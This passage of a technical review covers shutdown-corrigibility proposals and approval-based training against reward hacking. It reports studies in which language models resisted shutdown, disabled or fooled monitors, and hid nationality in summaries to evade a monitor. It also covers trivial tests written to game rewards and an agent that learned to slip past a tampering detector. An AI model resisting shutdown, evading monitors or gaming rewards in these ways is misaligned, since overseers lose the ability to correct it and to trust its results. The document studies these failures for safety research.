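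| As above, with compensation instead, and avoidance costs a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| As above, with compensation, and avoidance pays a little | Avoids it | Negative |

Hard-coded obedience gives 0.9 because the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which yields 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one. The last two rows concern a simple form of utility indifference, in which the agent gets as much for shutting down at the button as it would expect to get by carrying on from there. This works only if the agent has to give something up to avoid the button. Carey considers it just as realistic that the agent would gain something, for instance by reusing the button's parts. Even a trivial gain would bring back the loss of 50.

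Compensation that kept the agent exactly indifferent to shutdown at every moment would not help either. Shutting down would always tie with the best alternative, so the agent's best action would often be undefined. Designers could break these ties by having the agent defer to the person, but it would then have to ask about everything and would lose the autonomy that made it useful.

### When indifference benefits the user

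In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt identify conditions under which these problems do not arise. They call a policy beneficial if the person's expected utility is at least 0, a neutral level, and prove that an agent is beneficial if it meets three requirements. It must be obedient, shutting down itself and everything it has started when the person asks. It must ensure vigilance, meaning that the person asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. It must be cautious, so that a shutdown would leave the person no worse off than the neutral level. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

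Utility indifference, with a large enough penalty for staying on after a request, gives a beneficial policy under four conditions:

- When the agent does its best on the assumption that nobody will ask it to stop, the person stays vigilant.
- The agent can still shut down everything it has started.
- Both instructions remain possible whatever the agent does.
- Shutting down is harmless under every policy.

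The machinery on the building site violates the second condition, because once the machines are running without a stop command, the agent cannot halt them. Causal indifference has weaker requirements, namely that an obedient policy exists and that the agent's best policies keep the person vigilant and make shutdown harmless. The agent then avoids building helpers that won't stop, because it prepares for a shutdown request while it still can.

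The condition about vigilance is the hardest to guarantee, because indifference gives the agent no reason to keep people well informed. Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a person who wants the system off half the time and always gives the right instruction unless the system manipulates them. Manipulation earns the system some reward directly, so it manipulates under either kind of indifference, and sometimes the person fails to ask for a shutdown they wanted. Each such failure gives them a utility of −4, and their average utility is −0.25, whereas a system that shut down would have given them 0. The system changes the instruction only as a side effect of seeking that reward, so a stronger form of indifference to the instruction would not have stopped it.

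Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that imposes obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. The algorithm guarantees the benefit whenever some policy satisfies all three. But they define vigilance and caution in terms of the person's real utility function. Designers who had that function could have the agent maximize it instead, so in practice they would have to approximate vigilance and caution.

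### Holtman's safety layer

The car factory comes from Holtman's attempt to satisfy all five conditions at once. He adds a safety layer to an agent with any utility function. The layer includes a balancing term of the kind Armstrong proposed, which the agent calculates when someone presses the button. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large class of non-hostile worlds and that it meets the five conditions and a sixth of his own.

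The word "preservation" in Holtman's title refers to the agent's reason to keep its utility function intact. An agent that can rewrite itself or build successors normally protects its goals from change, which makes it resist correction. With the layer in place, the agent has the same reason to protect key parts of the layer. This is Holtman's answer to the result that an indifferent agent would give up its shutdown behavior for even a tiny gain. He tested the design on simulated agents that predict the future perfectly by running a copy of the simulated world, so the results do not depend on how well an agent learns.

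The guarantee doesn't cover worlds that contain forces strong enough to break the layer, and Holtman leaves open how an agent could fail gracefully after a successful attack. In later work, he describes an agent that provably meets all five conditions but is still less corrigible than its designers would like, so meeting them is not enough to make an agent safe to correct. The layer also doesn't recover the 152 lost in the car factory, because an agent can earn that profit only by lobbying against the button press.

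### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Elliott Thornley had proved that, under conditions such as transitive preferences, an agent that prefers one outcome of a button press to the other will reliably act to bring it about whenever it can. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents that have no such preference. They would have Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent prefers five coins to three in a ten-step game, but it has no preference between any ten-step game and any twenty-step game. With some further assumptions, Thornley proves that it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time.

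Researchers train for this with a reward that shrinks each time the agent repeats a length it has recently chosen. They then measure two things. Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths, which is highest when the agent chooses all of them equally often:

Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

Usefulness compares the coins that the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length:

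Usefulness = Σ P(length) × (coins collected ÷ most coins possible at that length)

When an agent can choose between a short game and a long one, an agent that always postpones shutdown and collects every coin scores 1 on Usefulness and 0 on Neutrality. An agent that picks each length half the time scores 1 on both, no matter how many coins it gives up by choosing the short game. Usefulness therefore doesn't measure the loss that Thorstad objected to.

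Simple agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) learned to be useful and neutral in small grids. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) extended the work to neural networks and language models. On grids they had not trained on, the networks scored 0.74 on Usefulness and 0.75 to 0.77 on Neutrality. Their Usefulness was 11% or 17% higher than that of conventionally trained agents, depending on the algorithm, so the training did not make them worse at collecting coins in an episode of a given length, and may have helped. The language models scored at least 0.99 on Usefulness and 0.65 to 0.88 on Neutrality.

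A harder test let language models accept a loss to influence when shutdown would occur, which a neutral agent would never do. Training reduced the average probability of accepting the loss from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from more than half to about 1% or less. The training clearly carried over to a new situation, but the models would still accept the loss in about a quarter to a third of cases if they sampled their choices from these probabilities.

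An agent can also lose value just by ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose that this chance is 0.1%, and that some preparation loses 1 unit of value if the agent shuts down and gains 2 if it survives. An agent that gives the two lengths equal weight calculates a gain of 0.5 and makes the preparation. Its true expected value is −0.999 + 0.002, or about −1. If the stakes are K times as large, the expected loss is nearly K. This is the same bad bet as before, with survival in place of the hidden mechanism, except that the agent is also preparing to keep running after a command meant to shut it down.

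Thorstad questions whether the problem is serious enough to justify such losses. He discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behavior in three models by explaining exactly how to shut down. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance, and notes that nothing in the task could do serious harm. But clear instructions help only if people know in advance what to forbid, and in one case in Hudson's experiments, models interfered with their shutdown as soon as they learned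 they could.

### Accepting updates as if refusing them

Hudson claims to make almost any goal corrigible "without sacrificing performance". His transformation covers shutdown and any other change to the agent's goal that people send through an approved channel. It has three steps:

1. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts updates and one that refuses them at no cost. An agent that can refuse for free has no reason to spend anything on preventing a request.
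2. The agent gets its whole reward for an action as soon as it chooses, before anything happens. The reward is the long-run value that the original goal would give the action if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it does refuse.
3. Accepting updates earns a small bonus.

Hudson illustrates this with an agent that has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the direct path disables the tile. Suppose the target is ten steps away and the detour to the button adds four steps. The other numbers are from Hudson's experiment: a reward of 32 that shrinks by 5% per step, a 90% chance of a request, and a bonus of 8.

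| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Press the button first, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |
| Go straight, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |

The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts a request if one comes. Hudson proves that, until the first request, it serves the original goal as well as the original agent would. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself, and that an action's results don't depend on which goal the agent has.

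The guarantee of no lost performance therefore holds only until someone requests a shutdown. Over the whole run, the transformed agent earns 1.9 instead of a possible 19.2. Designers will usually accept this loss of about 17 because it comes entirely from a shutdown that people chose. They also do better than they would with an agent that cannot refuse and wastes four steps on the detour.

A less welcome loss arises because the agent never considers what happens if someone interrupts it. The reward is calculated as if the agent refuses every update. Hudson counts this as an advantage, because the possibility of an interruption doesn't distort the agent's choices. But an agent operating a crane might have to choose between swinging a load over a busy street and taking it the long way round. The short way is worth 10 if the crane finishes and −1,000 if someone stops it halfway. The long way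 is worth 9, or 0 if someone stops it. With a 5% chance of a stop, the short way has a true expected value of −40.5 and the long way 8.55. The transformed agent compares 10 with 9, takes the short way and loses about 49 in expected value. Hudson suggests that designers can make shutdown safe through the original goal. Here they would have to penalize swinging loads over streets, because the agent never expects to drop the load and a penalty for dropping it would not be enough.

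The problem in Carey's last case also remains after the transformation. Because the agent can refuse at no loss, it has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid the button. But if it can gain a little by dismantling the button for parts, the original goal favors doing so, and so does the transformed goal. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel always leaves the agent worse off.

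To cover helpers and successors, Hudson adds a penalty large enough to outweigh any gain from creating an agent that doesn't accept updates. This would make the agent on the building site include the stop command in any agent it creates, if designers can list the actions that create agents that don't accept updates. He leaves a full definition of those actions to later work.

Hudson's grid experiments used 64 training runs for each method. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89 to 92% of runs, about as often as the tile sent a request. The other methods, including a large reward for shutting down, stayed below 10%. When the approved channel was switched off, the transformed agents reached the target every time. In a second experiment, an agent earned a reward for any fruit it picked, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picks only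 ripe fruit. In the setting with the most fruit, ordinary agents refused 95% of updates and picked about 24 fruits. Transformed agents accepted 98% of updates and picked about 2.4 fruits before the new policy took over. This is a large loss by the original goal, but the supervisors did not want the agents to pick unripe fruit.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. They were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the goal was to pass the tests and the prompt mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases and tried to disguise their reasoning in 17%. With the transformed goal, these rates fell to 1% and 0.1%. The models still cheated on 92% of the tasks,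 about as often as before, and the monitor detected nearly all of the cheating.

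## Approval-based training: no credit for influencing later reward

Hudson's language models kept cheating on their coding tests because passing them earned the reward. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores high without doing what its designers wanted. If it does so by interfering with whatever produces the score, such as a sensor, a file or a person's judgment, researchers call it reward tampering. Two training methods try to prevent some forms of both by changing which effects of an action earn credit.

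Both methods rely on approval, a score that an overseer gives an action for how good it looks, including its later consequences. The overseer can be a person or another program. Because the score already includes later consequences, an agent trained on approval can pick the action with the highest score at each step. Such training is called myopic, or short-sighted.

### Scoring an action that the agent did not take

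Myopic training on approval still leaves room for tampering. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant could raise its scores by making the user easier to please. To model this, let δ(s, a) be the overseer's true approval of action a in situation s. The action leads to a new situation, where tampering may have added an amount c to any score the agent receives.

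In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the overseer to score the other, k. Training then credits that score to k.

| Training | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | δ(s, a) + E[c, given that the agent does a] |
| Decoupled approval | δ(s, k) + E[c, given that the agent follows its policy] |

In the second row, the amount added by tampering no longer depends on the action being scored, so it can't change the ranking of actions. The ignored variable is the distortion of the score, and the baseline comes from the agent's own policy, as under Taylor's rule.

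Suppose working deserves an approval of 1, and tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score. Under ordinary approval, tampering scores 10 and working scores 1. Under decoupled approval, if the agent tampers 30% of the time, tampering adds an average of 3 to both scores, so working averages 1 + 3 = 4 and tampering averages 0 + 3 = 3. Working scores 1 more on average however often the agent tampers, so training makes tampering rarer and no real value is lost.

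This depends on tampering raising all scores equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. Some actions may raise only the scores for questions about themselves, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is good. If tampering adds 10 only to scores for tampering, the agent in the example sees an average of 3 for tampering and 1 for working, and training reinforces tampering. Working scores higher only if the agent tampers less than 10% of the time, so decoupling can keep tampering rare but can fail to remove it once it is common.

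It also makes the overseer's job harder, because the overseer has to judge actions whose results nobody will see.

### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode. The agent reads its feedback from two blocks, with the distance between them representing the score, and it can push or throw the blocks. An episode counts as tampering if the displayed and real feedback ever differ by more than 10.

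The overseer that gave the approval scores was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. Its scores therefore reflected good foresight, but they were not designed to discourage tampering.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average real reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
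| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the gain in real reward came from myopic training on approval. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but they did not seek one out. With policy gradients, decoupling then cut tampering by two-thirds but raised the real reward by only 0.3, leaving it 1.1 below that of an agent with secure rewards.

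The detector, a network trained to recognize tampering, had caught every case of it by an earlier agent. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

In a second task, the overseer's network had learned to disapprove of tampering. All the agents trained on approval tampered in only 1 to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling made a bigger difference in 1,000 small random problems where tampering could add more to the score than the task itself. An agent succeeded if it earned at least 80% of the real reward that the overseer's own policy would have earned. Agents succeeded in every problem with decoupling and in 35% without it.

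Drawing the two actions separately is not quite enough for Q-learning. When an agent tampers often, it also asks about tampering more often, so questions about tampering tend to coincide with inflated scores. The agent then credits tampering with scores that the question did not cause, much as Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner credited its current move with the reward for an earlier one. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to questions the agent rarely asks. In a test with two actions, the agent preferred the right one at least 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% of runs without it.

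### Training each step separately

Decoupled approval keeps an action from inflating its own score. A second method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), deals with plans in which an early step sets up a reward for a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper with the same lead author as the path-specific method. They call reward hacking multi-step if it needs at least two steps that would not have earned the reward separately.

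Let r(s, a) be the immediate reward for an action and A(s, a) the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

| Training | What each action maximizes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(s, a) + E[later rewards, given a] |
| MONA | r(s, a) + A(s, a) |

MONA treats later rewards as the ignored variable and uses the overseer's forecast as the baseline. Later rewards still train the later steps, but earlier steps get no credit for them, much as if a stop-gradient separated the steps. In terms of path-specific objectives, MONA removes every path from an action to its utility that runs through a later step.

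Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on later situations or rewards. It still has such an incentive on the approval for its current step, so it can gain by making that step look better than it is. They accept this because they expect people to detect a single misleading step more easily than a misleading plan. Developers who train a chatbot on ratings of individual replies already use a similar short-sighted objective.

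### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both kinds had the same rewards and differed only in whether credit passed back from the second step to the first.

In the first environment, the model reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code. Another language model scores the tests on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. The reward for the code is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character.

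After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had begun to write trivial tests. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. This code avoids a penalty of 0.016 because it is eight characters shorter than code that sorts the list. The model trained with MONA sorted the list.

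Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the training reward but lower on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA therefore improved real performance, although Farquhar and colleagues show the difference only as curves. They also told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a model that is trying to write good code.

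In the second environment, the model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. A monitor penalizes any reference to nationality. The model earns 1 if its decision matches the correct answer in the data and −1 if it doesn't. The designers made up the data so that nationality always gives the correct answer, while income minus expenses gives it 70% of the time. A model that ignores nationality can therefore earn an average of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for its decisions.

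MONA reached about 0.4. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the ordinarily trained model's score as near-perfect (close to 1). The monitor almost never penalized either model. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Changing applicants' nationalities sharply reduced the ordinarily trained model's score but left MONA's about the same.

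MONA loses almost 0.6 per application by the stated measure. The designers wanted decisions that ignore nationality, so they would count the whole difference as a gain.

The monitor did not cause the hidden code. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the results hardly changed. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. Arditi and colleagues later found that models also encoded nationality in a variant of the task with no monitor.

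The third environment is a four-by-four grid where an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The stated reward is 1 for every box, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both into the hole. The real task's reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, extracts the final rates for neural networks from data that Google DeepMind released. The two reward columns follow from those rates if we leave out a penalty of 0.01 per step.

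| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended | Stated reward | Reward for the real task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1.91 | 0.08 |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The MONA agent scores 0.91 lower on the stated measure but 0.92 higher on the real task. MONA also worked on an agent that started out hacking every time. That agent stopped hacking about as quickly as a new agent learned the task, so the method can remove a hack an agent already uses as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

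The researchers also tried a game in which two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the models to take turns winning at very low prices. The models never settled on this, and both training methods led to the same competitive bidding.

### What the overseer fails to foresee

Hacking earns reward in these environments, so MONA performs best in them. It does worse when a good plan depends on a step whose value the overseer can't see.

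Suppose a warehouse robot acts in two steps. In the first, it either labels the shelves, for a reward of −1, or waits, for a reward of 0. In the second, it fetches orders, for a reward of 10 if the shelves are labeled and 4 if they aren't. The total reward is therefore 9 for labeling and 4 for waiting. The overseer correctly expects a reward of 4 in the second step after waiting, but may underestimate the reward of 10 after labeling.

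| Overseer's forecast with labels | Score for labeling | Score for waiting | Robot's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 4 | Label | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | Label | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Wait | 5 |

In the last row, the overseer sees no use for the labels and misses a benefit of 6. Labeling itself lowers the payoff by 1, so the loss is 5. If the labels added K instead of 6, the loss would be K − 1, which grows without limit as K increases. In the second row, the overseer underestimates the labels' benefit by 4, but nothing is lost because the robot still ranks its options correctly.

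*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a similar condition for a different kind of training, in which the agent adds up the rewards for all its steps. It shows that the behavior with the highest total reward also has the best final outcome only if the step rewards preserve the right order of actions.

In the general bound on the loss, the remainder M(a) is here the later reward that an action brings minus the overseer's forecast of it. The loss is therefore at most the overseer's underestimate of the best action's later reward plus any overestimate of the chosen action's. For the robot, this bound is 6.

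Small errors can add up over a long task. If the overseer's forecast is always within e of the value of the best continuation, each wrong choice loses at most 2e, so a task with T steps loses at most 2eT. With e = 0.05, the limit is 0.1 for one step and 10 for a hundred steps.

The next step can often correct a mistake. A reply under the blog post gives the example of an agent that books a restaurant table through a website. If an inattentive overseer approves a click on the menu, the agent wastes a step, but the overseer should then approve going back. The reply also recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which would prevent many such errors. Neither remedy helps with the warehouse labels, because the overseer never finds out what the robot could have earned with them.

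Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer correctly forecasts what the best possible continuation would earn. They also prove a weaker guarantee for forecasts of what a human expert would earn by taking over after the agent's next step. The agent then does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can depart from the expert's choice when another action would leave the expert better off.

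Such forecasts still miss steps that would help only the agent. If the labels are barcodes that only the robot can read, an overseer who imagines finishing the job by hand sees no use for them, and the robot loses 5. An overseer who instead predicts what the robot will do with the barcodes can approve them. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second kind of forecast to be the right choice in many cases, since people can often judge a plan they could not carry out.

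The MONA paper's example of a plan beyond human judgment is a move in the board game Go. The program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016, and experts first took it for a blunder but later considered it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn the move, because an overseer would have scored it as a mistake. In Go, the stated reward is exactly what the designers want, so the entire loss would be a loss of real value. When the stated reward has gaps, the overseer's inability to judge such plans removes credit for hacks as well as for brilliant moves.

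### How much noise the training can stand

Farquhar and colleagues varied the overseer's foresight in the camera environment by calculating approval from a policy that does the task as intended, then adding different amounts of random noise. With more noise, agents trained to consider only one step completed the task less often.

A rough calculation shows why. A move in the wrong direction usually delays the box by two steps, which lowers the value of the situation by only 0.02. If the noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.01, a bad move looks better than a good one about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.9, one of the levels in the experiment, this happens 49% of the time, which makes the advice almost worthless.

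The agents could make up for poor approval by looking further ahead. In this variant of MONA, an agent counts its own rewards over the next few steps and uses approval only for what comes after. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons were long enough for the agent to find the hole but too short to plan the hack. When the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe too. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess and leave a margin.

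Looking further ahead doesn't always help. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that considers one step earns 91 and an agent that considers two loses 91, because the second step looks attractive but leads to a bad outcome.

### Approval based on results

An overseer with poor foresight could try the step out and see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then using the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The hidden code came back because the agent, though it could no longer coordinate with its later self, could still use a summary's tone to steer the frozen copy to the right answer.

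They describe a range of ways to produce approval, here in rough order from safest to least safe.

| Source of approval | Steps that can earn credit |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task alone | Steps that would help the overseer |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Steps whose use the overseer can see |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Steps that the forecasters expect to pay, including hacks they notice |
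| The overseer finishes the task in a trial run | Steps that help or steer the overseer |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Steps that pay in the simulator, including hacks |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Every step that pays, as in ordinary training |

Toward the bottom of the table, approval reflects more of what actually happens, so the agent loses less by the stated measure but regains the incentive to hack. For instance, a trader in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and bet on a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price was high.

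### Language-model agents since 2025

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit in a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code kept this from increasing the model's reward, but MONA would not have stopped it.

Work on agents that use software tools shows that a judge of single steps is easily misled. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes an agent that is supposed to fix a program and test it repeatedly, but can satisfy a language-model judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. The paper adds automatic checks that can only subtract points, so the agent can't gain any by gaming them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns more generally that models trained directly on a learned judge of reasoning steps can exploit that judge's flaws. In terms of the bound, such an agent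 seeks out actions the overseer overestimates, so the average accuracy of approval can be a poor guide to the loss.

Farquhar and colleagues, drawing on arguments by Richard Ngo, also note that a model may have picked up long-term goals elsewhere in its training. It could then choose a step that commits it to a longer plan, even though MONA doesn't reward it for doing so.

In early 2025, MONA's creators advised against using it on the systems of the day, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. The case for the method has become stronger since. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports agents that only pretend to use their tools and agents that deceive their evaluators over several steps, and it lists MONA among the remedies.

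Readers of the blog post asked for tests on tasks that the researchers had not chosen because they could be hacked, which would show how much performance MONA gives up in ordinary work. The researchers agreed, and explained that training language models over many steps had been very difficult when they began. Another reader asked whether the overseer could do equally well by choosing the actions itself. The loan results suggest not, because the trained model improved on its starting level even though its monitor was the same model without the extra training. But the trained model also learned from the correct loan decisions, which the monitor did not provide.

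Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera environment with one that learned from examples. One simple classifier estimated how likely a step was to lead to the intended behavior, another estimated how likely it was to lead to the hack, and the difference between the estimates served as approval. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Its average reward on the real task was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent gets by wandering for all 50 steps.

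The overseer's share of this loss is hard to determine because Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. The short training may also explain why there was no hacking, since an agent that can barely push one box into the hole is unlikely to block a camera and push in two.
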